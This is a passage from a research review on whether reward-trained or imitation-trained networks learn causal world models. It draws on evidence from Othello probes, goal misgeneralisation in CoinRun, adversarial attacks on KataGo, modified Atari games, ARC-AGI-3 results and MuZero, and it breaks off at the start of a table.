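
The best-known evidence for imitation comes from the board game Othello. A player places a disc and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours on the board to know which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games in which both sides made random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as A4 and H6, without being given the rules or any description of the board.

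The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. Memorisation can't explain this, because a second model, trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, against about 26% on an untrained network. The linear probes did badly partly because of the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes can read the board if the labels say which discs belong to the player about to move, instead of which are black. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose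 unsuitable labels, even though the network does represent the information.

Next, Li and colleagues edited the activations to flip a single disc and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer because the network partly restored the original disc. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

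So a network trained purely by imitation had built a state representation and used it even in positions unlike any in its training. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and found that these models had also learned the layout of the board.

A network trained on chess can encode the board in its activations and still predict moves that are illegal on that board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to predict chess moves. The networks with the most training data predicted a legal move at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games, and probes could read the board from their activations. Balogh and Jelasity then had an opponent steer games towards positions where the probe was least accurate. With a network trained on 10 million random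 games, 86% of the illegal moves that followed were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

Balogh and Jelasity also calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the reading of the board, and the direction that would improve the predicted move. The two were almost at right angles, which suggests that the network wasn't using the board information to choose its move. However, they examined only the last layer, while Li and colleagues edited from the middle of the network onwards. A chess network might use the board information in its middle layers and still carry an unused copy in the last layer.

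### What a robot's network reveals about the next few seconds

A representation of the board covers only the current state. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked inside OpenVLA, the robot model that Liu and colleagues later trained by SFT and RL, for information about what comes next. OpenVLA had learned from demonstrations, without a reward. Molinari and colleagues describe it as a product of RL only because they count behaviour cloning as a special case of RL.

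OpenVLA turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its main layers then process. Molinari and colleagues trained probes to predict how the average embedding would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps, using 400 episodes of simulated household tasks. They measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

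On one set of tasks, the best probes reached an *R*² of 0.18 for the next step and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Changes over the shortest distances were the hardest to predict because most of the change from one step to the next is noise. For every set of tasks and every distance, probes with access to the activations did better than probes with only the current embedding.

This shows that the network adds information about the future to its input, but some of that information may simply be the robot's planned movement. If the activations encode that the arm is about to move left, a probe can learn to predict what the camera will show, even if the network makes no such prediction. Molinari and colleagues did not test whether the probes could predict what would happen if the arm moved right instead. They also did not edit the activations to find out whether OpenVLA uses the information, because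 averaging over the whole image had made such edits impractical.

Variety in the training data mattered here too. The original OpenVLA, which learned from a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations, showed more of this knowledge than versions trained further on the household tasks themselves. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of it.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a network can pass the usual tests despite having a poor model of its world. They trained language models on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". Some models learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, others from the shortest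 routes under varying traffic, and others from random walks.

Nearly all the next turns the models proposed were legal, and probes could usually read the current intersection from the models' activations. Vafa and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes.

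They also simulated detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model carry on from there. The last four columns give the share of trips that the model completed by a legal route:

| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Same-place test | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
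| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | at least 99% | at least 99% | 74% |

A model that nearly always found the shortest route could not find its way after a few wrong turns. This is another case of compounding error, because an efficient driver's routes never include the way back from an out-of-the-way street. A random walk is a very poor demonstration of how to reach a destination, but it covers the streets much more fully than efficient routes do.

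The random-walk model is hard to compare directly with the shortest-route model because it was larger and had about 40 times as much data. But the model trained on varying traffic was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model, yet it handled detours no better than the shortest-route model. Model size and the amount of data alone therefore don't explain the difference, and the variety of the data is the most likely cause.

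Even the random-walk model failed half of the same-place tests. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by its directions, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Occasional random errors can't account for this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

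They applied the same tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 98% on the same-place test, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the random-game network completed 97% of its games legally and the championship network completed 5%. But the amounts of training data again differed greatly, with 20 million random games and about 112,000 championship games.

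Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks allow a fairer comparison, because one was trained on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 games between strong players. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, and the one trained on strong players' games did so in 82%. When the opponent instead played the legal move the network rated most probable, the figures were 42% and 51%, so random games gave no clear advantage with that many training games.

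The range of positions in the training data still had a large effect on what the chess networks could do. A network trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust, making an illegal move in under 40% of games against the most effective opponent. When games began with 60 random moves, it made an illegal move in 86% of them. Strong players avoid most legal chess positions, and a network trained on their games may look competent because its moves keep leading back to positions like those in its training data.

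An RL agent that explores will also visit positions that a good player would avoid, but an imitator trained on the same exploratory play could get the same benefit.

### Orbits without gravity

Wide coverage isn't always enough. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for systems it had never seen had an *R*² above 0.9999. The researchers asked whether it had found Newton's law of gravity or only regular patterns in the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

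The researchers trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five didn't include distance at all. For a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

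However, the comparison model had a large advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on its mass, because heavy and light planets fall towards the sun alike. The test therefore required a number that can barely be inferred from the orbits. This may explain some of the nonsense in the formulas, but not the missing distances, because the network had access to each planet's distance from the sun.

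Training on positions alone did not require the network to represent force. A method that works for most orbits is good enough, and different methods may work for different orbits. But in 2023, Pablo Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, after building his laws of motion into its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also studies how built-in assumptions guide what such networks learn.

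Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect of the training target in Othello. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often output the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the correct board. Predicting moves had required only enough information about the board to work out which moves were legal, so the network tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as if they were the same.

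They also taught networks made-up facts about Othello boards, using only a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same board. A language model that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Li and colleagues' edits show that such a network can use its internal board to predict moves, but not that it will use the board to learn something new.

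### One language model trained both ways

Each of the networks above learned either by reward or by imitation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the two directly. They wanted to explain the pattern that Chu and colleagues had reported, in which RL generalises and SFT memorises. They took two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained one copy of each by SFT and another by RL on the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' experiment. Some of the scores were:

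| Model and test | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| 4B, science questions (SciQ) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| 4B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| 7B, mathematics | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| 7B, science questions (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| 7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |

On the common-sense test, CommonsenseQA, the 7B model gained nothing from RL but kept an ability that SFT mostly destroyed. The 46-point gap between the RL and SFT copies is therefore due to damage from SFT. The 4B model improved by 30 points after RL, but its original score was no better than guessing among the five answers offered for each question. Rewards for correct mathematics contain no facts about everyday life, so RL probably made the model better at using knowledge it already had.

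To see what had changed inside the copies, Shi and colleagues used a tool called a sparse crosscoder. This is an extra network that learns one list of features for several models at once. For each piece of text, it may switch on only a few features, and from these it has to reconstruct the activations of every model. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each model, and the total size of those weights shows how much that model relies on it. When comparing a trained copy with the original, Shi and colleagues calculated

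size in the trained copy / (size in the original + size in the trained copy).

A feature of equal size in both models scores 0.5. One of size 9 in the trained copy and 1 in the original scores 0.9, so it belongs mostly to the trained copy.

Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features that scored above 0.8 and nearly erased some of the original ones, while RL did little of either. The 50 features most distinctive of the SFT copy appeared early and mostly stayed, whereas those of the RL copy kept changing until late in training. A crosscoder covering the original and both copies showed the same pattern.

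Shi and colleagues attribute these differences entirely to the training method, but the source of the solutions also differed, as it had for Huan and colleagues. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so each update could change the weights much more. Either the source of the solutions or the learning rate could have given the SFT copy more new features, even if imitation itself did no harm.

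They then looked for the features behind RL's success on other subjects. They collected questions that the original model got wrong and the RL copy got right, and picked out the features that were much more active in the RL copy. Fifty features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model met this condition on all five non-mathematical tests.

Switching these features off made the RL copies fail 14% to 46% of the questions they had previously got right. Turning them up in the original models, with no further training, made those models correctly answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions they had previously got wrong. The edits also affected results on two tests that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge, and that RL strengthened the features that use it.

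The way Shi and colleagues chose the questions weakens this conclusion. They used only questions that the RL copy had answered correctly and the original model had answered incorrectly, so almost any disturbance would lower the copy's score and raise the original's. On PIQA, one of the two additional tests, each question has two possible answers, so a model that switched to guessing would get about half right. The edits raised the original models' scores on it by only 28 and 33 points. The gain of 56 points on SciQ is harder to explain by guessing. Bush and colleagues compared their results with the effect of random weights, but Shi and colleagues report no similar comparison using edits to randomly chosen features.

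These features also concern examination questions, not the results of a model's actions. None of the studies described here compares causal world models in matched networks, one trained by reward and the other by imitation. A good first step would be to train a network of the same design as the Sokoban agent by behaviour cloning on the agent's recorded games. The same probes and edits would then show whether the network had learned the agent's planning as well as its moves.

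## Tests of reward-trained agents in altered and unfamiliar environments

Researchers can also test for a causal model without examining the network's internals. They change the agent's environment in a way that a person who understood the environment would easily handle, then observe what the agent does. Agents trained by RL have often excelled in training and then failed these tests, which is the most direct evidence against the strong claim. The agents that passed had usually trained on a very wide range of tasks.

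### New levels of the same game

RL researchers used to train and test most agents in the same game, which made it hard to tell a skill from a memorised list of moves. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and others at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which a program generates as many levels as a researcher wants. Researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it on new ones.

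In almost every game, agents trained on a small number of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but sometimes it took as many as 10,000 levels to close. An agent trained on 100 levels can earn most of the available reward by memorising what to do in each, but with 10,000 levels it is easier to learn to jump over pits than to remember where every pit is.

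The rules and the goal stay the same from level to level, so Procgen tests only a mild kind of novelty.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made a slightly larger change to CoinRun, a Procgen game. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, but in the test it could be anywhere the player could reach.

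The agents still dodged the enemies and crossed the gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't prevent this. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, and this one collected it in 59.13% of the test levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

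To find out what their agent was aiming for, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its critic's estimates of future reward, however, were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to them. Neither the critic nor the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned that the coin caused the reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for it.

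Agents made similar mistakes in other games. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to pick up the keys shown in its inventory.

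Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They suggest that an agent's abilities correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to an understanding of the reward. The CoinRun agent may therefore have learned a good deal about what its jumps do while learning the wrong thing about what earned points.

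Although RL let the agent experiment, it also had little opportunity to learn whether the coin or the end wall brought the reward. The coin was beside the wall and touching the coin ended the level, so the agent could hardly reach one without the other. A person would probably go for the coin because coins are valuable in other games. An agent trained by imitation would have faced the same ambiguity, but Langosco and colleagues did not train one for comparison.

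Agents collected far more of the moved coins when just 2% of their training levels had a coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they appeared. Mazes required more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

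### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The researchers had themselves created the weakness involving the coin's position. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others instead used RL to train an attacker to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so the attacker could practise against it until it found a strategy that worked. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat the attacker.

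An adversarial program beat the Go program KataGo mainly by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The same tactic worked on other superhuman programs, and a strong human player learned to win with it without computer help.

KataGo lost because it misjudged which positions were good, even though its world model was accurate. It looks ahead using the actual rules of Go, so it can predict the board after any sequence of moves without error. But it learned to judge positions from its own games, which presumably contained few such rings. An accurate model is therefore not enough for an agent to cope with unfamiliar situations, since the agent also has to evaluate what the model predicts.

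In 2024 Tom Tseng and others tested three defences. One added hand-built examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training, another alternated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

### Easier versions of Atari games

An attacker makes the game harder, so a program that loses to one may still have understood the game it trained on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues therefore made games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They modified 17 Atari games with HackAtari, a tool that overwrites values in a game's memory, and tested agents trained by several RL algorithms.

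In their version of Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the change stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, and the change removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. These are typical scores for agents trained with two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA:

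| Change to the game | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent often stands still | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

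The PPO agent's Pong score fell from 18 to −15 when it played a weaker opponent, which corresponds to going from a 21–3 win to a 6–21 loss.

The IMPALA agents were more robust, and their average score stayed above that of human experts even in the changed games. But they lost more than half of their advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with about 130 people. The people's scores rose in 13 of those games, fell slightly in one where the change also added police cars, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

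The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15, so they could learn as they went. The agents' weights were fixed. The PPO agents also saw only the last four frames, so they could not remember during a game that something had changed. People also brought a lifetime of experience with moving objects.

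Not all of these failures concern world models. An agent that fails because the ball has turned red, for example, has a problem recognising objects. To test whether poor object recognition explained the failures, Blüml and colleagues included agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most of them still did badly when the behaviour of the game changed.

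The Kangaroo result is closer to the CoinRun one. Players earn points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the joey. Without the monkeys, the agents could no longer earn points that way and had no other strategy that worked.

In *HackAtari* (2024), agents that trained on modified games mastered them, so the networks were able to learn the changes. Agents that met the changes for the first time during a test lost points. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Atari games from scratch, which let them change rules that HackAtari can't, and trained PPO agents on 15 of them. These agents also did worse under most of the changes, including many that made the game simpler. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score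 doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood the game.

### Following the opponent in Pong

The Pong result is the clearest case of an agent relying on the wrong cause. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the two are nearly always at about the same height. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe how RL agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, an agent that had reached the maximum score moved the wrong way and missed the ball.

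Looking at which parts of the picture influenced the agent would not have revealed this mistake, because the ball and both paddles appeared to matter, as they would for a player who understood the game. The mistake is of the same kind as causal confusion in imitators, but this agent had played the game and received a reward. It could move only its own paddle, so it had no direct way to test how the opponent's paddle was related to the ball.

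Dillies and colleagues argue that an agent with a causal world model would follow the ball, so it would cope if the opponent changed. They built a program called COMET to extract such a model. It records the game's memory while someone plays, then searches for simple equations that predict how each value changes. For example, it might find that the ball's new height equals its old height plus its vertical speed. A language model then labels the variables.

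From about 8,000 steps of Pong, COMET correctly identified the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. But it also inferred that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. This is nearly always true and simpler than the real rule, which compares the heights of the paddle and the ball. COMET had made much the same mistake as the agents, even though it could read the game's memory. Dillies and colleagues propose letting COMET intervene, for instance by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the rule for the paddle still holds. They had so far made such changes only by hand, and they did not test whether an agent using COMET's model would play better against a hidden opponent.

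These Atari studies show that training on reward often fails to produce the causal knowledge implied by the strong claim. They don't show that imitation would have done any better, because none of them trained imitators on the same games. De Haan and colleagues' imitators also relied on a misleading cue in Pong.

### Training on a vast range of tasks

One reply to these results is that the agents trained too narrowly. Training on only one version of Pong doesn't reward a PPO agent for learning which parts of the game could change. In 2023, a DeepMind team tested much broader training with its Adaptive Agent (AdA).

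AdA learned by RL in a simulated three-dimensional world with a vast number of possible tasks. Each task had its own layout, goal and rules for what happened when objects touched, such as two objects disappearing and a third appearing in their place. The rules were sometimes hidden, so the agent had to discover them by trying things. It had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

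AdA was tested with fixed weights on tasks whose rules it had not encountered before. It experimented, remembered the results, and improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks all improved its performance. These tests are the best evidence that RL can produce an agent that adapts to a changed environment, because they changed the causal rules as well as the goals. However, the new rules were of the same general kind as the old ones. AdA was also trained to predict future rewards, so it isn't a pure case of model-free RL.

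In 2024 Michael Matthews and others used a system called Kinetix to train an agent by RL on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent could then solve some human-designed puzzles it had never practised on. Training it further on difficult puzzles also worked better than training a new agent on them from scratch.

AdA's adaptability may not depend on learning directly from reward. In 2022 Michael Laskin and others at DeepMind trained a network to imitate the learning histories of RL agents, from first attempts to final skill. The network then got better with practice at tasks it had never seen, even though its weights were fixed. As with Lampinen and colleagues' imitators, the demonstrations included the process of finding out what works, but RL agents had to produce those histories first.

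### Unfamiliar games without instructions

General-purpose AI models now have the broadest training, but they are not always the best at familiar games. *AtariBench* (2026) compared vision-language models with RL agents that had each trained on a single Atari game, and the RL agents came first in 14 of 16 games. Unfamiliar games are a better test of what broad training achieves.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a collection of such games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resembling existing games. They kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it on their first attempt. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, including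 the 55 used to test leading models.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical person. If the person completes the level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)², up to a limit slightly above the human score. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

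The scores rose quickly during 2026. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
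| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists five entries above 97% by late November, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, but doesn't label the setup used for each score.

Some of the early difficulty apparently came from having to read the games as grids rather than from finding the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test in March, completed every level. The text versions were not exact copies, though, because some of the puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones.

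OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a low score in the standard setup may reflect forgetting rather than an inability to work out the game.

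The records of GPT-6 Astra's play offer more direct evidence of a world model than the scores do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down the positions of objects, the rules they followed and the steps of its plans in a compact notation of its own. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs that simulated the game and searched for solutions. In a maze with guards, one of these programs compared its predictions with what happened.

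This is a world model in the strict sense, and Astra built it while its weights were fixed. Sutton had argued that an LLM can't learn from unexpected results because its weights don't change, but in these games, at least, notes and memory were enough for Astra to do so. But the games are simpler than most real situations. ARC Prize points out that their rules and goals are fixed and nothing happens by chance.

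### An undisclosed mixture of training methods

ARC-AGI-3 can show that a model learns the rules of an unfamiliar world, but not which kind of training produced that ability. Developers train the leading models by both imitation and RL, and don't publish how much of each they use or the full list of training tasks. Astra's habit of checking a simulation against the results could have come from imitating programmers, from rewards for solving problems, or from both.

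Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was developed after the release of ARC-AGI-3 and that Anthropic had not explained the model's improvement. The article suggests that Anthropic could have collected labelled examples of people exploring and recovering from mistakes, then used RL to reward the same behaviour. If so, even the training aimed at these games would have combined imitation and reward.

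Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found a much smaller improvement there. Opus 5 described the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making its first move, which suggests it already knew that kind of game. On a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated case, and that Opus 5's overall results on Witness had improved.

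A controlled experiment would start with two copies of the same pre-trained model. One would learn to play a large set of games by RL, and the other would learn by imitating the first copy's games, including its failed experiments. Both would then play games that neither the models nor their developers had seen. Hou and colleagues' results in mathematics suggest that the two copies might perform similarly, but nobody has reported such an experiment with games like these.

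## Agents also trained to predict their world

Another way to test the strong claim is to train RL agents to predict what happens next, as well as to earn reward. If reward alone gave an agent a good world model, this extra training should help little, because the agent would already know most of what it could learn from prediction. In most experiments, the extra training has helped, sometimes a great deal.

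That doesn't settle the matter, because adding prediction practice also changes training in other ways. The agent gets a signal at every step instead of one reward at the end, and it gets more practice at producing orderly output. Either could help the agent even if it learned nothing new about its world. The most informative experiments therefore include a control in which the agent practises predicting the wrong things.

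### Practising and planning inside a model

Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known agents that learn a model of their environment and use it. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and others published in 2020, repeats three steps. First, it acts in the real environment and records its observations, actions and rewards. It then trains a world model on these recordings. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's, the model works on images compressed into short lists of numbers, but it also predicts the reward. Finally, Dreamer trains its policy inside the model. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the result, and they repeat this for 15 imagined steps. A critic estimates the reward expected after those steps.

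Dreamer's model also has to reconstruct the image from its internal numbers, so training encourages it to keep information that has no bearing on reward. Hafner and others later tested the effect of this in DreamerV3, a version that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In separate tests, they stopped either the reconstruction or the predictions of reward and value from shaping the internal numbers. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction, so in this agent, at least, learning to predict reward and value was a poor substitute for learning to reconstruct images.

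DeepMind's MuZero, also published in 2020, plans its moves in Go, chess and Atari games with a model it has learned for itself. It has three learned functions:

- *h* turns the recent observations into an internal state, *s*⁰;
- *g* takes a state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state;
- *f* takes a state, and predicts its value and the probability of choosing each move.

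Suppose *g* and *f* predict that moving left earns a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, while moving right earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 5. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. MuZero's search repeats this calculation over many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

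MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and the moves its own search favoured. Its internal states don't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so it can represent two positions identically if they differ only in the colour of the sky. This makes it the nearest thing to a world model learned from reward, although its designers built in the separate function for predicting the next state.

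### MuZero with new levels and new policies

In 2021 Ankesh Anand and others at DeepMind added a kind of prediction that MuZero's original training lacked. They trained some versions to reconstruct images and others to predict their own later internal representations, then tested them and a model-free agent on new levels of the Procgen games.

Planning, the extra prediction and a greater variety of training levels each improved performance on new levels. Combining them gave the best generalisation results on Procgen at the time. MuZero's reward-based model had therefore left out something useful. But the same additions did not always help in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, where the agent had to transfer what it had learned to different tasks. The Procgen results also provide little evidence about changed worlds, because only the levels were new.

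Planning may also help less than it appears to. In another 2021 study, Jessica Hamrick and others at DeepMind switched parts of MuZero's planning on and off. Planning helped most during training, when it produced better moves to learn from and better data, but planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation.

A model that captures what actions do should be able to evaluate any policy, even one the agent has never followed. In 2023 Jinke He and others tested this with MuZero and found that its model could not reliably evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limited how far planning could improve on the agent's current behaviour. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its policy directs the search towards familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

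Suppose an agent always crosses a river by the bridge. Its model may predict the value of that route exactly and be badly wrong about swimming. If the bridge closes, the agent has to rely on its prediction about swimming, which training did the least to make accurate. So a model learned from reward can be good enough for excellent performance and still not support the strong claim, which is about what the agent does when its usual behaviour no longer works.

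### Causal structure in learned models

Learning to predict doesn't guarantee a causal model either. Nan Rosemary Ke and others tested this in 2021 with small visual worlds whose causal rules they could set. In one, changing an object's colour changed the colours of other objects according to a hidden causal graph. In another, heavy blocks pushed lighter ones but not the reverse. The researchers varied the number of objects and the complexity of the graph, and tested how well different networks predicted the results of actions and helped an agent reach a target arrangement.

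Networks with separate parts for separate objects generally did better than a single undivided network. This fits the hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues that a model should have a separate part for each causal mechanism. All the networks trained on prediction, so the differences came from their design, which suggests that an agent may need a suitable structure as well as the right objective.

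Studies of the internal representations of more recent world models have so far revealed more about how they represent the current state than about whether they represent causes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two models trained to predict the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones much as a language model does. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an *R*² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an *R*² of 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, they predicted the ball's position with an *R*² of at least 0.95.

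A probe on the raw pixels failed to find the ball, so the models' processing had made it easier to locate. But a probe on the part of IRIS that compresses images already reached an *R*² of 0.83, and the part that predicts the future added only 0.02, so these probes mostly found a state representation.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations in the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts produced larger changes in its predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the ball's position, because larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Li and colleagues had checked that their edits to the Othello network produced the right new moves. A similar test for Pong would shift IRIS's representation of the ball's position and check whether the opponent's paddle follows the ball in the predicted frames, then shift the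 representation of the paddle's position and check that the ball stays on course.

### Language agents that predict what happens next

Language agents make prediction easy to add, because the environment replies in text. In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, the action "go to sidetable 1" might produce a description of a mug and a tomato. The agent can learn to predict that reply with the same network it uses to choose actions. Four methods published between 2025 and 2026 do this at different stages of training:

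| Method | When it trains on prediction | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
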